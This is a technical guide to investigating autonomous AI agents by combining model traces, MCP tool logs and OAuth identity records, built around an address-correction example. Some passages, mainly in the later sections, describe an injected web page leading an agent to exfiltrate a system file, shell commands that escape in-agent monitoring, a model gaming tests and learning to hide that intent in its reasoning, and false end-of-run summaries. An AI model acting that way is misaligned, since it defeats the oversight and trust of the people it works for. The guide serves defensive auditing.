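# Observing autonomous AI agents: combining model traces with tool logs and identity records

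## How an agent's action passes through several systems, and what each one records

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, other software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. A language model on its own produces only text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how, without tools, the model suggests a list of steps and the user carries them out one at a time, such as opening the calendar or updating customer records. An agent takes those steps itself, usually through systems that belong to different owners. For example, the model may run on one company's computers while the customer records are stored on another's. Each system can record its own part in the work, but none has a complete record.

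An investigator works mainly from three records to establish what an agent did and whether it had permission. The model trace holds what the model read and wrote, including the actions it requested. The tool log comes from the systems that received those requests, or from a gateway in front of them. The identity log comes from the service that gave the agent its permissions, and lists sign-ins, approvals and the credentials it issued, refused or withdrew.

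The harness is the software around the model. It assembles the model's input, carries out the actions the model requests and returns the results. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, describes it as the runtime environment that supplies control logic, constraints and observability (the means of telling from outside what a system is doing). In the survey's example, an agent adds a feature to a large codebase, and the harness puts the steps in order, checks the outputs and deals with failures. Since everything the model reads or writes passes through the harness, it is the obvious place to keep the model trace. A run is one agent working on one task from start to end, and a well-built harness gives each run its own identifier.

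### Logs, traces and spans

A log is a list of entries that a program writes as things happen, normally with a time and a short description. For example, a web server adds an entry for every request it receives. Such a log is easy to keep and search, but an entry rarely shows which entries in other programs' logs belong to the same piece of work.

Tracing supplies that connection. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for monitoring data. Its *Traces* defines a span as one unit of work, with a name, a start time, an end time and an identifier. Each span also carries its trace's identifier and, unless it is the first span (the root span), the identifier of its parent, the step that gave rise to it. A program can use these fields to rebuild the tree of steps even when the spans come from different machines. According to the OpenTelemetry specification, the events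 in one trace may cross process, network and security boundaries. For an agent, the root span might cover the run, with a child span for each exchange with the model and another for each tool call.

The word "trace" has two uses here. In OpenTelemetry, a trace is a tree of spans, which may contain only timings and tool names. A model trace includes the text that the model read and wrote. Many harnesses store the model trace as spans with that text attached, which explains the shared word.

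### From a request to a tool call

Suppose a clerk in a company's customer service department types a message telling an agent that customer 4471 has moved and asking it to correct the address to 12 Mill Lane. The harness, which the company or its software supplier operates, starts a run. It can record the clerk's user name, the exact message and the time, but it cannot check whether the customer has moved.

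Next the harness builds the model's input from its standing instructions, the clerk's message and a list of available tools. A tool is a function that a program offers, with a name, a plain-language description and a schema that formally defines the arguments it accepts. The tool in this example is `update_address`, which takes a customer number and a new address. The harness sends all this to the model, often over the internet to the company that operates it. That company can record the text it received, the text its model returned and the account that paid for the exchange. It cannot see the customer database, and it learns who the clerk is only if the harness includes that information.

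The model answers with a tool call, a request that the harness use a named function with given arguments. Here the call names `update_address`, with 4471 and "12 Mill Lane" as the arguments. The database has not changed yet. The overview of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, describes the application intercepting the model's call, routing it to the right place and returning the result. The harness can also refuse the call or ask the clerk to approve it first. The standard's specification page, *Tools* (2026), recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call and that applications show the inputs before sending them, but many agents run without anyone watching. If the clerk is asked to confirm the call, the harness is best placed to record the approval.

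By now the harness holds the main part of the model trace: the input, the output, the requested call and any reasoning text the model's operator makes available, though that text may be incomplete. The model trace is normally the only one of the three records that contains the clerk's own words.

### The Model Context Protocol

The harness still has to reach the program that offers `update_address`. Developers once wrote a separate connection for every pairing of application and service. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, in 2024 as a common way to make these connections, and the protocol's home page compares it to a USB-C port. MCP has three parts: hosts, clients, and servers. The host is the application in which the agent runs, and it includes the harness. Inside the host, each client communicates with exactly one server. The server is the program that offers the tools,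 and it may run on the same machine as the host or on someone else's.

The designers deliberately limited what a server can see. According to the architecture page of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the full history stays with the host. This protects the privacy of the clerk and the company, but it also means that the server's operator has a log of requests without the conversation that led to them. The same is broadly true when an agent calls a web service directly instead of through MCP, since the service receives the request and seldom anything that came before it.

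An MCP tool call is a short message containing a request number, the method `tools/call`, the name of the tool and the arguments. In the version released on 28 July 2026, each request sent over the web must also carry the method and the tool name in its headers, the labelled lines that precede the body. A gateway, a program that all traffic passes through on its way to the server, can then log both without reading the body.

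The same version removed sessions. Previously, a server could give a client a session identifier, and calls that carried the same one evidently belonged together. Now each request is self-contained. It should name the client program, but in the sample request that the Model Context Protocol (2026) published with the release, the client is "my-app", version 1.0. A label like that identifies the software, but not the clerk or which of the hundreds of runs the software may have going sent the request. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) does document fields in which a client can send OpenTelemetry identifiers with a request, so operators can choose to link requests to traces.

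### Who gave permission

Before the MCP server touches a customer record it needs to establish that the caller may do so. MCP borrows its method for this from OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for someone without having that person's password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, defined four roles and illustrated them with a woman who wants a printing service to print photos that she keeps on a photo-sharing site:

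- The resource owner can grant access to the protected material. She is the resource owner, and when the owner is a person the usual word is simply user.
- The client is the program that asks for access on her behalf, here the printing service.
- The authorisation server checks who she is, obtains her approval and issues the credential.
- The resource server holds the photos and accepts the credential.

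In the address correction, the clerk is the user, but the records belong to the company and the clerk can pass on only the access the company allows. The MCP client inside the harness is the OAuth client and the MCP server is the resource server, as Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specifies. The authorisation server is often part of the company's identity provider, which staff also use to sign in to its other systems.

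The first time the harness calls the MCP server, it has no credential, so the server rejects the request and points it to the authorisation server. The harness opens the authorisation server's page in a browser, where the clerk signs in and approves the access. The browser brings a short code back to the harness, which exchanges it for an access token. The harness then repeats the request with the token attached, as it must for every later request.

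An access token is a string of characters that represents a limited permission. Its scope is the set of things it allows; reading customer records and changing them might be separate scopes. Its expiry is the time after which the server must reject it. The authorisation server may also issue a refresh token, which the harness can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires, even if the clerk is not present. An agent can therefore run at night using an approval from the previous afternoon, and the only new entry in the identity log will be the exchange.

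Hardt allows two kinds of token, and the choice affects what the authorisation server can log. A token may be a reference that must be looked up to find what it permits, or it may contain the permission and a digital signature, which the MCP server can check without contacting another system. With signed tokens, the authorisation server may have no record that the harness used the token. Its log will show that the clerk approved this client for this scope at, say, 9:02, and that the token was valid for an hour, but it will not include customer 4471. The log lists the agent as the client, under an identifier that the harness must obtain before it first asks for approval and that many runs of the same software may share.

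There are also cases in which the identity log has no approval to show. OAuth lets a client obtain a token on its own behalf, with no user involved. Authorisation in MCP is optional, and a server on the same machine as the host, if it communicates through the machine's standard input and output, is supposed to take its credentials from the environment. In practice that often means a key that somebody put in a settings file months ago. (The MCP specification refers to OAuth 2.1, a consolidated version that Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026), in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, still had in draft in September 2026; the document of 2012 remains the published standard.)

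### The call arrives and a row changes

The MCP server, which may belong to the company or to the supplier of its customer database, now receives the call and the token. It must check that the authorisation server issued the token for this MCP server and that the token has not expired. If either check fails, the server returns a 401 code. If the token is valid but its scope is too narrow, the server should return a 403 code and state the required scope, and the harness may then ask the authorisation server for a token with wider scope. The tool log should record these refusals as well as successful calls, because refusals show what the agent attempted.

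Once its checks pass, the server runs its own code and sends an instruction to the database. The server's operator can record the time, the tool, the arguments, the identity in the token and the outcome, but MCP does not require this. For security, the tools page says servers must validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and clean up outputs, but does not list logging among these requirements. The recommendation to log tool use for audit applies to clients, meaning the harness side, so an organisation that wants a tool log independent of the harness has to arrange for one.

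Suppose the clerk wrote 12 Mill Lane but the model requested 21. The server receives a well-formed call with a valid token from an approved client, and its log entry looks exactly like the entry for a correct change. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) argues that searching system logs for abnormal patterns is inadequate for failures specific to agents, and that an agent can complete a task without succeeding at it. Here, someone can find the error only by comparing the call's arguments with the clerk's message, which is in the model trace.

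The last system in the chain is the database. Its operator can see the effect of the action, and can preserve the old address beside the new one if the database keeps a history of changes, which many databases don't do unless someone turns it on. The MCP server usually signs in to the database with its own account, so the database's log names that account for every change, whichever clerk or agent was behind it. This log is also a tool log, because it records calls the database received, though they came from the MCP server rather than the harness.

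The server then returns the result. If a business rule rejected the address, the result is an error that the model can read, and the model may try again with different arguments. If the connection breaks, the client must send the request again under a new number, although the server may already have changed the row. One message from the clerk can therefore leave several calls in the tool log. The harness adds the result to the model's next input, and the model writes to the clerk that it has corrected the address. The model trace records that sentence as the model's output, but a model can produce it whether or not the row changed.

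The table compares the three records on each question an investigator would ask about the clerk's request, assuming each operator had switched logging on.

| Question | Model trace | Tool log | Identity log |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the user ask for? | The clerk's message in full | Tool name and arguments only | The scope that the harness requested |
| What did the model decide? | The requested call, with any available reasoning | The call as it arrived, without reasons | Nothing |
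| What did the systems execute? | The result that came back to the harness | The operation and its outcome | Nothing beyond the handling of tokens |
| Under whose authority? | The clerk's user name, if the harness stores it | The identity in the token, or the server's own database account | Who approved, for which client, with what scope and expiry |
| With what effect? | The returned result and the model's account of it | The old and new address, if the database keeps a history | Nothing |

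## What the record of the model's inputs and outputs contains, and what it leaves out

The harness could store every word it exchanges with the model, but its developers and operators choose what to keep, and an investigator may depend on that choice months later. A good model trace lets someone who had no part in the run reconstruct any single exchange: the text the model received, the tools it could have used, what it answered and what came back.

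### What a good model trace contains

A model does not remember earlier exchanges, so the harness normally sends it the whole history again each time. By the tenth exchange, the input may contain the standing instructions, the user's message, nine earlier outputs, the results of several tool calls and some documents the agent has looked up. When this text exceeds the model's limit, many harnesses drop or summarise the older parts. The clerk's message about customer 4471 might be shortened to "correct the customer's address", without the house number. If the trace holds only the new text from each step, it will not show that the number was missing from the model's input. The harness should therefore store the complete input as it sent it, or enough to rebuild it exactly. Some model providers store the conversation themselves, so the harness sends only the latest message and its operator needs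 another way to obtain the rest.

The trace should also record which version of the model produced the answer and how it was configured. The harness may request a model by a general name, such as "gpt-4", while the provider answers with a particular version, such as "gpt-4-0613", so the trace should include both names. It should also include the version of the standing instructions, because changing one sentence in them can change how every later run behaves, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words. Some providers accept a seed, a number that makes a repeated request more likely to give the same result but does not guarantee it. An investigator therefore cannot count on replaying a run and needs the original output.

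A model chooses a tool based on its name, description and schema, and whoever runs the tool's server can rewrite the description. These definitions are easy to forget because they seldom change. Suppose the server's operator changes the description of `update_address` from "changes a customer's postal address" to "changes any address on the account". The model may then start using the tool for billing addresses, although nobody has changed the harness or the instructions. The stored definitions would show the change. They also show which other tools the model had, for instance whether it could have looked up the current address before overwriting it.

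A single output can contain several tool calls, each with its own identifier. If the clerk asks for three corrections at once, the results may come back in a different order, and the identifiers show which result belongs to which request. The trace should keep the arguments exactly as the model wrote them and the results exactly as the model received them. These results can differ from what the server sent. If a harness shortens a list of 5,000 customers to the first 100, the model never sees customer 3,000. An investigator who reads only the server's full reply could then wrongly conclude that the model ignored a warning that the harness had removed.

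Some agents hand part of the work to a sub-agent, a second agent with its own instructions and exchanges with a model. The first agent usually sees only the sub-agent's final answer. If the trace records only that answer, it might include "I checked the address against the postal register" without showing whether the sub-agent searched the register. The harness should give the sub-agent's run its own identifier and record which run started it and what instructions the sub-agent received.

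The trace should also include human approvals. An entry containing only "approved" is weak evidence, because the clerk may have seen the prompt "Update this customer?" without the new address. The harness should record the text it displayed, who answered, when, and what they chose. If a standing rule approved the call automatically, the harness should record which rule.

Any reasoning text that the provider makes available should go in too.

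### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

Developers can give the fields of a span any name. If one harness uses `model` and another uses `llm_name`, a search for `model` will miss the second harness's spans. OpenTelemetry therefore publishes semantic conventions, which are agreed names and meanings for fields. The field names for generative AI begin with `gen_ai`.

These conventions are not finished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, where they still had the status "Development", and that the repository had no official release by 21 August. The field names below come from OpenTelemetry's main site around the time of the move, and some may have changed in the new repository.

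Each span has an operation name. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines `invoke_agent` for starting an agent and `create_agent` for setting one up, usually on a remote service. An exchange with the model is typically `chat`, and the use of a tool is `execute_tool`. There are also names for retrieving documents and for workflows that combine several agents. AAIF, the Agentic AI Foundation, describes the usual arrangement as a tree with `invoke_agent` at the top. The address correction would look like this:

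```
invoke_agent address-helper
├── chat model-a
├── execute_tool update_address
└── chat model-a
```

Each field has a requirement level: required, required only under a stated condition, recommended, or opt-in. An opt-in field stays empty unless someone turns it on. The table combines the levels for model exchanges and tool calls in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* with those for agents.

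| Content | Field | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Type of operation | `gen_ai.operation.name` | Required |
| Model provider | `gen_ai.provider.name` | Required for model exchanges |
| Model requested | `gen_ai.request.model` | Required if available |
| Model that answered | `gen_ai.response.model` | Recommended |
| Conversation | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | Required when available |
| Agent and its version | `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.agent.version` | Required where they apply or are available |
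| Standing instructions | `gen_ai.system_instructions` | Opt-in |
| Text sent to the model | `gen_ai.input.messages` | Opt-in |
| Text returned | `gen_ai.output.messages` | Opt-in |
| Tools offered | `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | Opt-in |
| Tool name | `gen_ai.tool.name` | Recommended |
| Tool call identifier | `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | Recommended if available |
| Arguments and result of a tool call | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Opt-in |

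Almost everything an investigator would want to read is opt-in. With the default settings, a trace of the clerk's request could show that an agent used `update_address` at 9:04 and that the model produced 180 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), but it would not include "12 Mill Lane" or "21 Mill Lane". An organisation can therefore follow the conventions correctly and still have no model trace in the full sense.

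OpenTelemetry leaves out instructions, inputs and outputs by default because they are often large and may contain personal information. Regulations may also restrict their storage, and the engineers who monitor performance shouldn't necessarily be able to read customers' messages. Operators who want the content can put it in the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable for uses such as test systems, or store it separately and put a reference to it in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, because it allows tighter control over who can read the text. The specification has not yet defined a common format for the reference, so each operator has to document its own.

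Even with content recording turned on, the record may be incomplete. Instrumentation, the code that produces the spans, may filter or shorten messages, and the system that stores them may have a size limit too small for a long conversation. The convention also defines the tool result field only for calls that succeeded. If a call failed, its span should hold a class of error, such as `timeout`, and the explanation given to the model may appear only in the input to the next exchange.

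Some useful facts have no standard field. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the list of `gen_ai` fields, has a field for a prompt's name but none for its version, for a human approval, or for the credential used in a tool call. Its field for the number of tokens the model used for reasoning shows that reasoning took place, but not what it contained. Operators can add their own fields for the missing items, but other organisations' tools will not recognise them.

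Version 1.37 of the conventions reorganised the chat history and replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, according to Greptime (2026), a database company's account of the changes. Instrumentation written for version 1.36 or earlier is supposed to keep producing the old format until the operator opts into the new one through the setting `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN`. A company may therefore have both formats in the same store, and an investigator who searches only for the new field name will miss records from agents that still use the old one.

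Products also differ in how much they supply. AAIF compares two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes. OpenClaw has an official plugin that exports spans for model calls, tool use and the assembly of the input. Hermes relies more on transcripts, and its users had an open request for structured traces with stable identifiers and parent-child timing. A transcript may contain all the text an investigator needs, but establishing which step caused which takes more work than with a structured trace.

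### Actions beyond the recorded call

Even a complete model trace records only what passes through the harness. Suppose an agent asks to run `python clean_up.py`. The harness starts the script and receives "done". Meanwhile, the script may have deleted a folder, started two other programs and uploaded `customers.csv` to an outside address. None of these actions passed through the harness, so the trace contains only one successful tool call. If the model wrote the script earlier in the run, the trace should contain its text, and an investigator can at least read what it was meant to do. If the script came with a downloaded package, the trace may contain only its name.

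*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single shell command is enough to escape monitoring inside the agent's software. In its example, an agent asked to tidy up some code reads a malicious web page and then inserts a backdoor into the program. Monitoring inside the agent's software might show only a successful "execute script" call. Seeing what the script did requires records from the operating system or the network.

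When a tool runs on someone else's server, the trace contains the server's reply but not the change it made. For example, `update_address` might return "OK" after placing the change in a queue, and the database might reject it an hour later. The tool might also do more than the reply suggests, such as changing the address on a linked business account. The model and the harness would have no sign of either. An investigator has to look at the server's log or the data itself to find out what the tool did.

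### Credentials inside and outside the harness

The harness normally attaches the credential for a tool call after the model has output the call, so the model neither receives nor chooses it. Developers have good reason to keep tokens out of the model's input, since the model can repeat anything in it. But this means a record of inputs and outputs does not show which token the harness used.

Suppose the harness has the clerk's own token, which covers customers in one region, and an administrator's key that a developer left in the settings file. The server refuses the clerk's token, so a fallback in the harness's code tries again with the administrator's key and succeeds. The model receives a single result, "address updated", and the trace looks the same as if the clerk had been entitled to make the change. The trace also doesn't show why the server accepted the key, because the server applied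 its own rules. A harness can record which credential it used, preferably by an identifier instead of the secret itself, but only the server's record can confirm which credential arrived.

Tokens can also leave the harness. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which the server accepts from anyone who presents them. An agent might copy its settings, including its token, into a bug report, and a stranger who reads the report could then call the customer database from another computer. The stranger's calls do not pass through the harness, so they do not appear in the model trace, and an investigator who has only the trace would not know about them. The server's log may record the calls under the agent's name, so an investigator who has only that log could blame the agent.

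### Agents that communicate through a shared service

Two agents can influence each other without any direct connection. Suppose one agent tests software and another maintains servers, and both can write to the company's issue tracker. The first agent writes in a comment that an old settings file still contains a working password. An hour later, the second agent reads the comment and uses the password. The first agent's trace contains a routine call to add a comment, and the second's contains a routine call to read comments.

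When one agent reads a comment that another left in an issue tracker, nothing in the spans connects their two traces. A span can point to its parent only if one program passes the parent's identifier to the next, and the tracker stores the comment without it. If the operator changed the default settings to keep content, the same text will be in both traces and a search can find it, but somebody must first suspect that the agents were in contact. The tracker's history is often a better starting point, since it normally shows who wrote each comment and when. Any evidence of who read a comment will usually be in the tracker's separate access logs.

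### Runs that leave no trace

A run may also be missing from the record, for example because an engineer started the agent from a laptop with a harness that has no instrumentation. Even in a well-monitored harness, some tools may lack instrumentation because application code often runs them directly. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add spans by hand where automatic instrumentation does not reach. People can also switch tracing off. OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability* advises developers who build tracing into an agent framework to provide a setting for this. That is reasonable for users who don't need tracing, but it leaves a gap if no one records the change.

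To save money, an operator may keep only a random sample of traces. The software often decides whether to record a span when it starts, based on little more than the operation, the provider, the model and the server's address. Nothing in that information shows that the agent will delete the wrong files 20 minutes later. If an operator keeps one run in ten at random, there is a 90% chance that the trace of a given harmful run will be missing. Sampling is therefore better suited to measuring average speed than to investigating one unusual run.

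OpenTelemetry's conventions offer a partial remedy. An instrumentation may let the operator attach a hook, which is the operator's own code, to receive the instructions, inputs and outputs of each model exchange. The hook should run whether or not sampling keeps the span, so the operator can sample the timings and still store all the text.

As OpenTelemetry points out in a 2026 post on missing telemetry, an empty dashboard looks the same whether nothing happened or the system stopped reporting. The lack of a trace is therefore evidence that an agent did nothing only if the harness is known to have been recording at the time and keeping every run.

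### When the model's account is wrong

At the end of a run, the model usually writes a summary, such as "I have corrected the address and checked that it was saved." The summary is the easiest part of the trace to read but often the least reliable, because the model can write it whether or not it is true. If the trace contains a call to `update_address` but no later call that reads the record, the trace alone is enough to show that the summary is false, because the model did not check through any recorded tool.

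The trace is not always enough to verify a model's statements, because the model may accurately report a tool result that was itself wrong, as with the change that the database rejected an hour later. An investigator should therefore check those statements first against the calls and results in the trace and then against the systems that received the calls.

### What the other records cannot show

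Despite these gaps, the model trace is often the only one of the three records that shows what the agent had read before it acted. If the database says 21 Mill Lane after the clerk's request, the clerk may have typed 21 by mistake. Or the clerk may have typed 12, but the agent opened a letter from the customer that said 21. Or nothing in the input said 21, and the model got it wrong. The server's log is identical in all three cases, but someone reading the model trace can tell them apart in a few minutes. Each case calls for a different remedy: speaking to the clerk, adding a rule about conflicting documents, or checking the model's arguments.

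The same evidence is essential when someone has manipulated the agent. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in a document or web page, hoping that a model will follow them. Zheng and colleagues tested this with an agent that was supposed to download and build a program. The program's instructions led to a web page with hidden text, and the agent then read a system file that lists the computer's accounts and sent it to an outside server. That server's operator would see only a file arriving. The record of the model's input would contain the hidden text, and if the attacker later changed the page, that record might be the victim's only copy.

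Finding a passage in the input still doesn't prove that it caused the action. A model may read thousands of lines before it acts, and an investigator can easily pick out the most sinister one. The case is stronger if the action follows soon after the passage and repeats a detail that appears nowhere else, such as the address of the outside server. An investigator can also rerun the input in an isolated environment, say 20 times with the suspicious passage and 20 times without it. If the agent sends the file in most of the runs with the passage and in none of the runs without it, the passage very probably mattered. This experiment is possible only if the harness kept the complete input, the tool definitions and the model's version.

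### How far to rely on written reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The provider may return the full text of this reasoning, a summary or nothing, so the trace may show less of why the agent acted than it appears to. Before quoting a passage, an investigator should find out whether it comes from the full text or a summary, since a summary may omit important reasoning.

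Even when the record includes the full text of a model's reasoning, that text can omit something that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. When the hint had evidently changed a model's choice, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Similarly, the customer's letter may have caused the address change even if the model's reasoning never refers to it.

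A model's reasoning can reveal a good deal when it is available. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) describes a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model that could read the reasoning detected 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only the actions and outputs. But when the researchers penalised the model during training for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing the intention down. How useful reasoning is as evidence therefore depends partly on how the provider trained the model, which the operator of a harness usually cannot check.

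These results conflict less than they seem to, because a model can take a hint on a multiple-choice question without writing anything about it, whereas a long programming task often requires it to work out intermediate steps in text. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) tested whether models could solve problems while following instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding a particular word. The models managed this far less often than they followed similar instructions about their final answers, so deliberate concealment may have been difficult for them. However, a model can leave out an influence without trying to hide it. Newer models may behave differently from those in any of the three studies.

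An investigator can learn more from what the reasoning contains than from what it omits. If it includes "the clerk's token was refused, so I will look for another one", the investigator has a strong lead and should next check whether the refusal and the search for credentials actually happened. If it includes no such sentence, the agent may still have searched. In the address case, if the model wrote that the customer's letter gave 21 Mill Lane and was more recent than the clerk's message, the investigator can look for the letter in the input, read the number and compare the dates. If there is no letter, the stated reason is false and the source of the 21 is still unknown.

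## Logging the tool calls where they arrive

In the address correction, the model trace contains the call that the harness sent to `update_address` and the reply, but not what happened in between. An investigator needs a record from the receiving side to see that. An organisation can make one inside the MCP server or other tool, at a gateway in front of it, in the audit log of the system behind it, or on the machine where the agent runs. Few organisations need all four for every tool. The choice depends on what each record would add, what it costs and who could alter it.

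### Inside the tool or MCP server

The server's own log can be the most informative log of a call, because the server's code resolves what the arguments refer to, determines whether to allow the call and receives the database's response. For example, if customer 4471 has a home address and a delivery address, the server can record which one it changed.

The log contains only what a developer chose to put in it. *Otto Support*, an article by the security company Bishop Fox, describes an MCP server that the company made vulnerable on purpose as a training exercise. The server kept a detailed log, but its password-reset tool also wrote temporary passwords to an ordinary text file that the logging system did not cover.

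Whoever runs the server can change its log, and so can an attacker who takes over the server. Bishop Fox advises forwarding entries to another system before a malicious server can delete them. This protects entries already forwarded, but a server that was malicious from the start can send false ones. The main drawback is the time developers need to add logging to each tool. If a supplier runs the server, the customer also has to negotiate access to the log, preferably before an incident.

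MCP's Logging feature doesn't produce an audit log. Under Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026), a server can send the client messages about a request in progress, such as "Connection failed". It may send them only if the client's request enables them, and even then it may send none. The client can keep or discard them. The messages must not contain personal information, so the customer's new address could not appear in them. The July 2026 version also deprecated the feature, which means that it will keep working for at least 12 months but new software should not adopt it. The suggested replacements are OpenTelemetry and, for local servers, the standard error stream, which programs use for diagnostic text.

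The specification lets server developers decide which tool calls to log, which fields to record, and how long to keep the logs. According to the US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), many implementations log nothing or only minimal operational details. That guidance came out in May, but the specification's July version added no requirement that servers keep an audit log.

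### At a gateway in front of the tool

A gateway can log calls to many servers in one format, including servers whose code the organisation cannot change. The team that operates the gateway is usually separate from the tools' developers, and the agent normally has no access to the gateway's files. The gateway's log is therefore useful for checking a server's own logs.

A gateway that logs only the tool's name from the headers will record `update_address` without the customer or the new address. A tool's developer can mark an argument, such as a region, for copying into a header. Model Context Protocol advises against doing this with personal data, because every intermediary can read the headers. The gateway still has to read the body to log most arguments.

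There are two other reasons to read the message body. First, a caller could put `get_address` in the header and `update_address` in the body. Model Context Protocol requires servers that process the body to reject such a mismatch, but if a badly written server accepts it, a log based on headers will name the wrong tool. Second, when a business rule rejects an address, the server returns an ordinary result containing `isError: true`, usually with an HTTP success code. A gateway that logs only the status code would count the rejected change as completed.

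The gateway's log doesn't record what the server does with a call, so it can't show which rows changed. It also misses calls that bypass the gateway, such as when an employee connects an agent directly to an outside server. Cloudflare, which sells network security services, publishes a tutorial on finding such connections by searching ordinary web traffic logs for the patterns of MCP messages. The NSA recommends regularly scanning the organisation's own network for unapproved servers, since these servers may change ports.

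A gateway is also one more service to run, and if it fails, the agents behind it lose access to their tools. It has to decrypt encrypted calls to read them, so an attacker who breaks in may find every agent's arguments and tokens in one place. The NSA describes MCP-aware security proxies as limited and still maturing, and urges caution in using them with sensitive data.

### Why a gateway misses local servers

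Many MCP servers run on the same machine as the agent. The harness starts such a server as a subprocess and exchanges data with it through two streams, the server's standard input and standard output. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specifies that the harness writes each call as one line to the standard input and reads the answer from the standard output. This text never enters the network, so a gateway elsewhere cannot intercept it.

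A local server may write diagnostic text to standard error, but the harness can ignore it. If the harness does, and the server keeps no log file, the model trace may be the only record of the call. A local server that only reads files on the laptop creates no network traffic. If the server queries the customer database, the network traffic includes a query from the laptop but not the tool call that led to it.

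This can affect a lot of software. TrueFoundry, a vendor with an interest in central gateways, gives the example of 50 developers who each run eight local servers, for a total of about 400 processes on 50 laptops. The NSA recommends a local server for private data because it reduces the risk of a leak, but an organisation that follows this advice may lose its central record of its most sensitive calls.

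It can recover that record by putting a gateway between the harness and the local server. The harness sends its call to the gateway, which can log it before passing it on. GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification* requires a gateway to support servers that run in a container, an isolated environment for running a program, and communicate over standard input and output. On a laptop, the harness can instead start a small program in place of the server, which copies each line to a log and forwards it. But somebody has to install this program on every machine, and a user who can edit the harness's settings can remove it.

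### In the system behind the tool

The database, cloud account or code host behind a tool often has its own audit log. This log is the closest of the four to the action's effect. It can also include changes that never passed through the tool, such as those made by a person who signed in to the database directly. Normally only that system's administrators can alter the log, so an agent's account should not have administrator rights there. The cost is often low, but coverage varies. Cloud providers commonly record changes to settings by default but charge extra to record every read, so the default log may miss an agent that copied data without changing anything.

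This log may record the wrong caller, because the MCP server usually signs in to the database with its own account. The clerk's token goes no further than the MCP server, which opens a separate connection with the key for an account such as `crm-service`. The database receives only that key, so changes by 30 clerks and their agents appear under one name.

tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) points out that MCP's authorisation rules cover the agent's call to the server but not the server's own calls to other systems. In its example, someone deletes a production resource through an agent, the audit log names the service account, and the response team cannot find out who was responsible.

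MCP forbids one apparent remedy, which is to forward the clerk's token to the database. One reason that Model Context Protocol (2025) gives is that a server cannot tell its clients apart when they present tokens that another service issued. According to Stacklok's *MCP server authorization for downstream access*, a system that receives a forwarded user token may also record only that token, with no sign that the request came through a server. The clerk would then appear to have changed the record personally.

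A better approach is for the MCP server to record the clerk's identifier and the database's transaction number in the same log entry, so that an investigator can match entries in the two logs. Many databases also let a program label a connection or query, and the server can use the clerk's identifier as the label, but the investigator then has to trust the server to write it correctly. Some systems accept delegated tokens that name both the person and the agent, which avoids this problem if every service on the route supports them.

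### On the machine where the agent runs

The operating system can record which programs started, which files they opened and which addresses they contacted. This record covers local MCP servers and actions that are not tool calls, such as those the script `clean_up.py` took after the harness started it. For an agent that writes and runs code on a laptop, it may be the only record of most of what happened.

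These records contain little information about what an action means. They might show that a process sent three kilobytes to the customer database over an encrypted connection, but not that it changed a customer's address. Linking the process to a particular tool call takes further matching. If the tool runs on someone else's server, the machine's record ends at the outgoing connection.

The agent may be able to alter logs stored on the user's machine. A local server normally runs with the same rights as the user who started the harness, so it can read or delete whatever the user can. Bishop Fox notes that coding agents such as Claude Code keep local data in the user's home directory, where a malicious server could read it. Security software that runs with higher privileges and sends its records elsewhere is harder to tamper with, but an organisation has to install it on every machine, store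 a large volume of entries and explain to staff what it collects.

For a tool that changes business data, it is sensible to start with the server's log, to understand the call, and the audit log of the system behind it, to confirm the effect. A gateway is more valuable when outside suppliers run many of the servers. For coding agents, the record on the machine should come first.

### What to record for each call

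Many servers would log the clerk's request like this:

```
2026-09-14T09:04:12Z tool=update_address status=ok
```

From this entry, an investigator can tell that the tool changed an address, but not whose address it was, what the new one is or who asked. A useful entry for the same call would be:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-09-14T09:04:12.381Z",
  "server": "crm-tools.example.com",
  "server_version": "3.2.0",
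  "tool": "update_address",
  "tool_definition_digest": "9f2c41d7",
  "arguments": {"customer": 4471, "address": "21 Mill Lane"},
  "object": "customers/4471/home_address",
  "decision": "allow",
  "reason": "token has scope customers:write",
  "result": "ok",
  "rows_changed": 1,
  "caller": "clerk-118",
  "client": "address-helper",
  "token_id": "tok-83d1",
  "run_id": "run-5520"
}
```

| Field | What it helps to establish |
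|---|---|
| Time | The order of events, if the systems' clocks agree |
| Tool and version | Which code ran, and whether it had changed since the last good run |
| Arguments, or a digest of them | Whether the call that arrived matches the one in the model trace |
| Object touched | Which record, file or account the arguments referred to |
| Decision and reason | Whether the server allowed the call, and under which rule |
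| Result | Whether the operation succeeded, failed or is still waiting |
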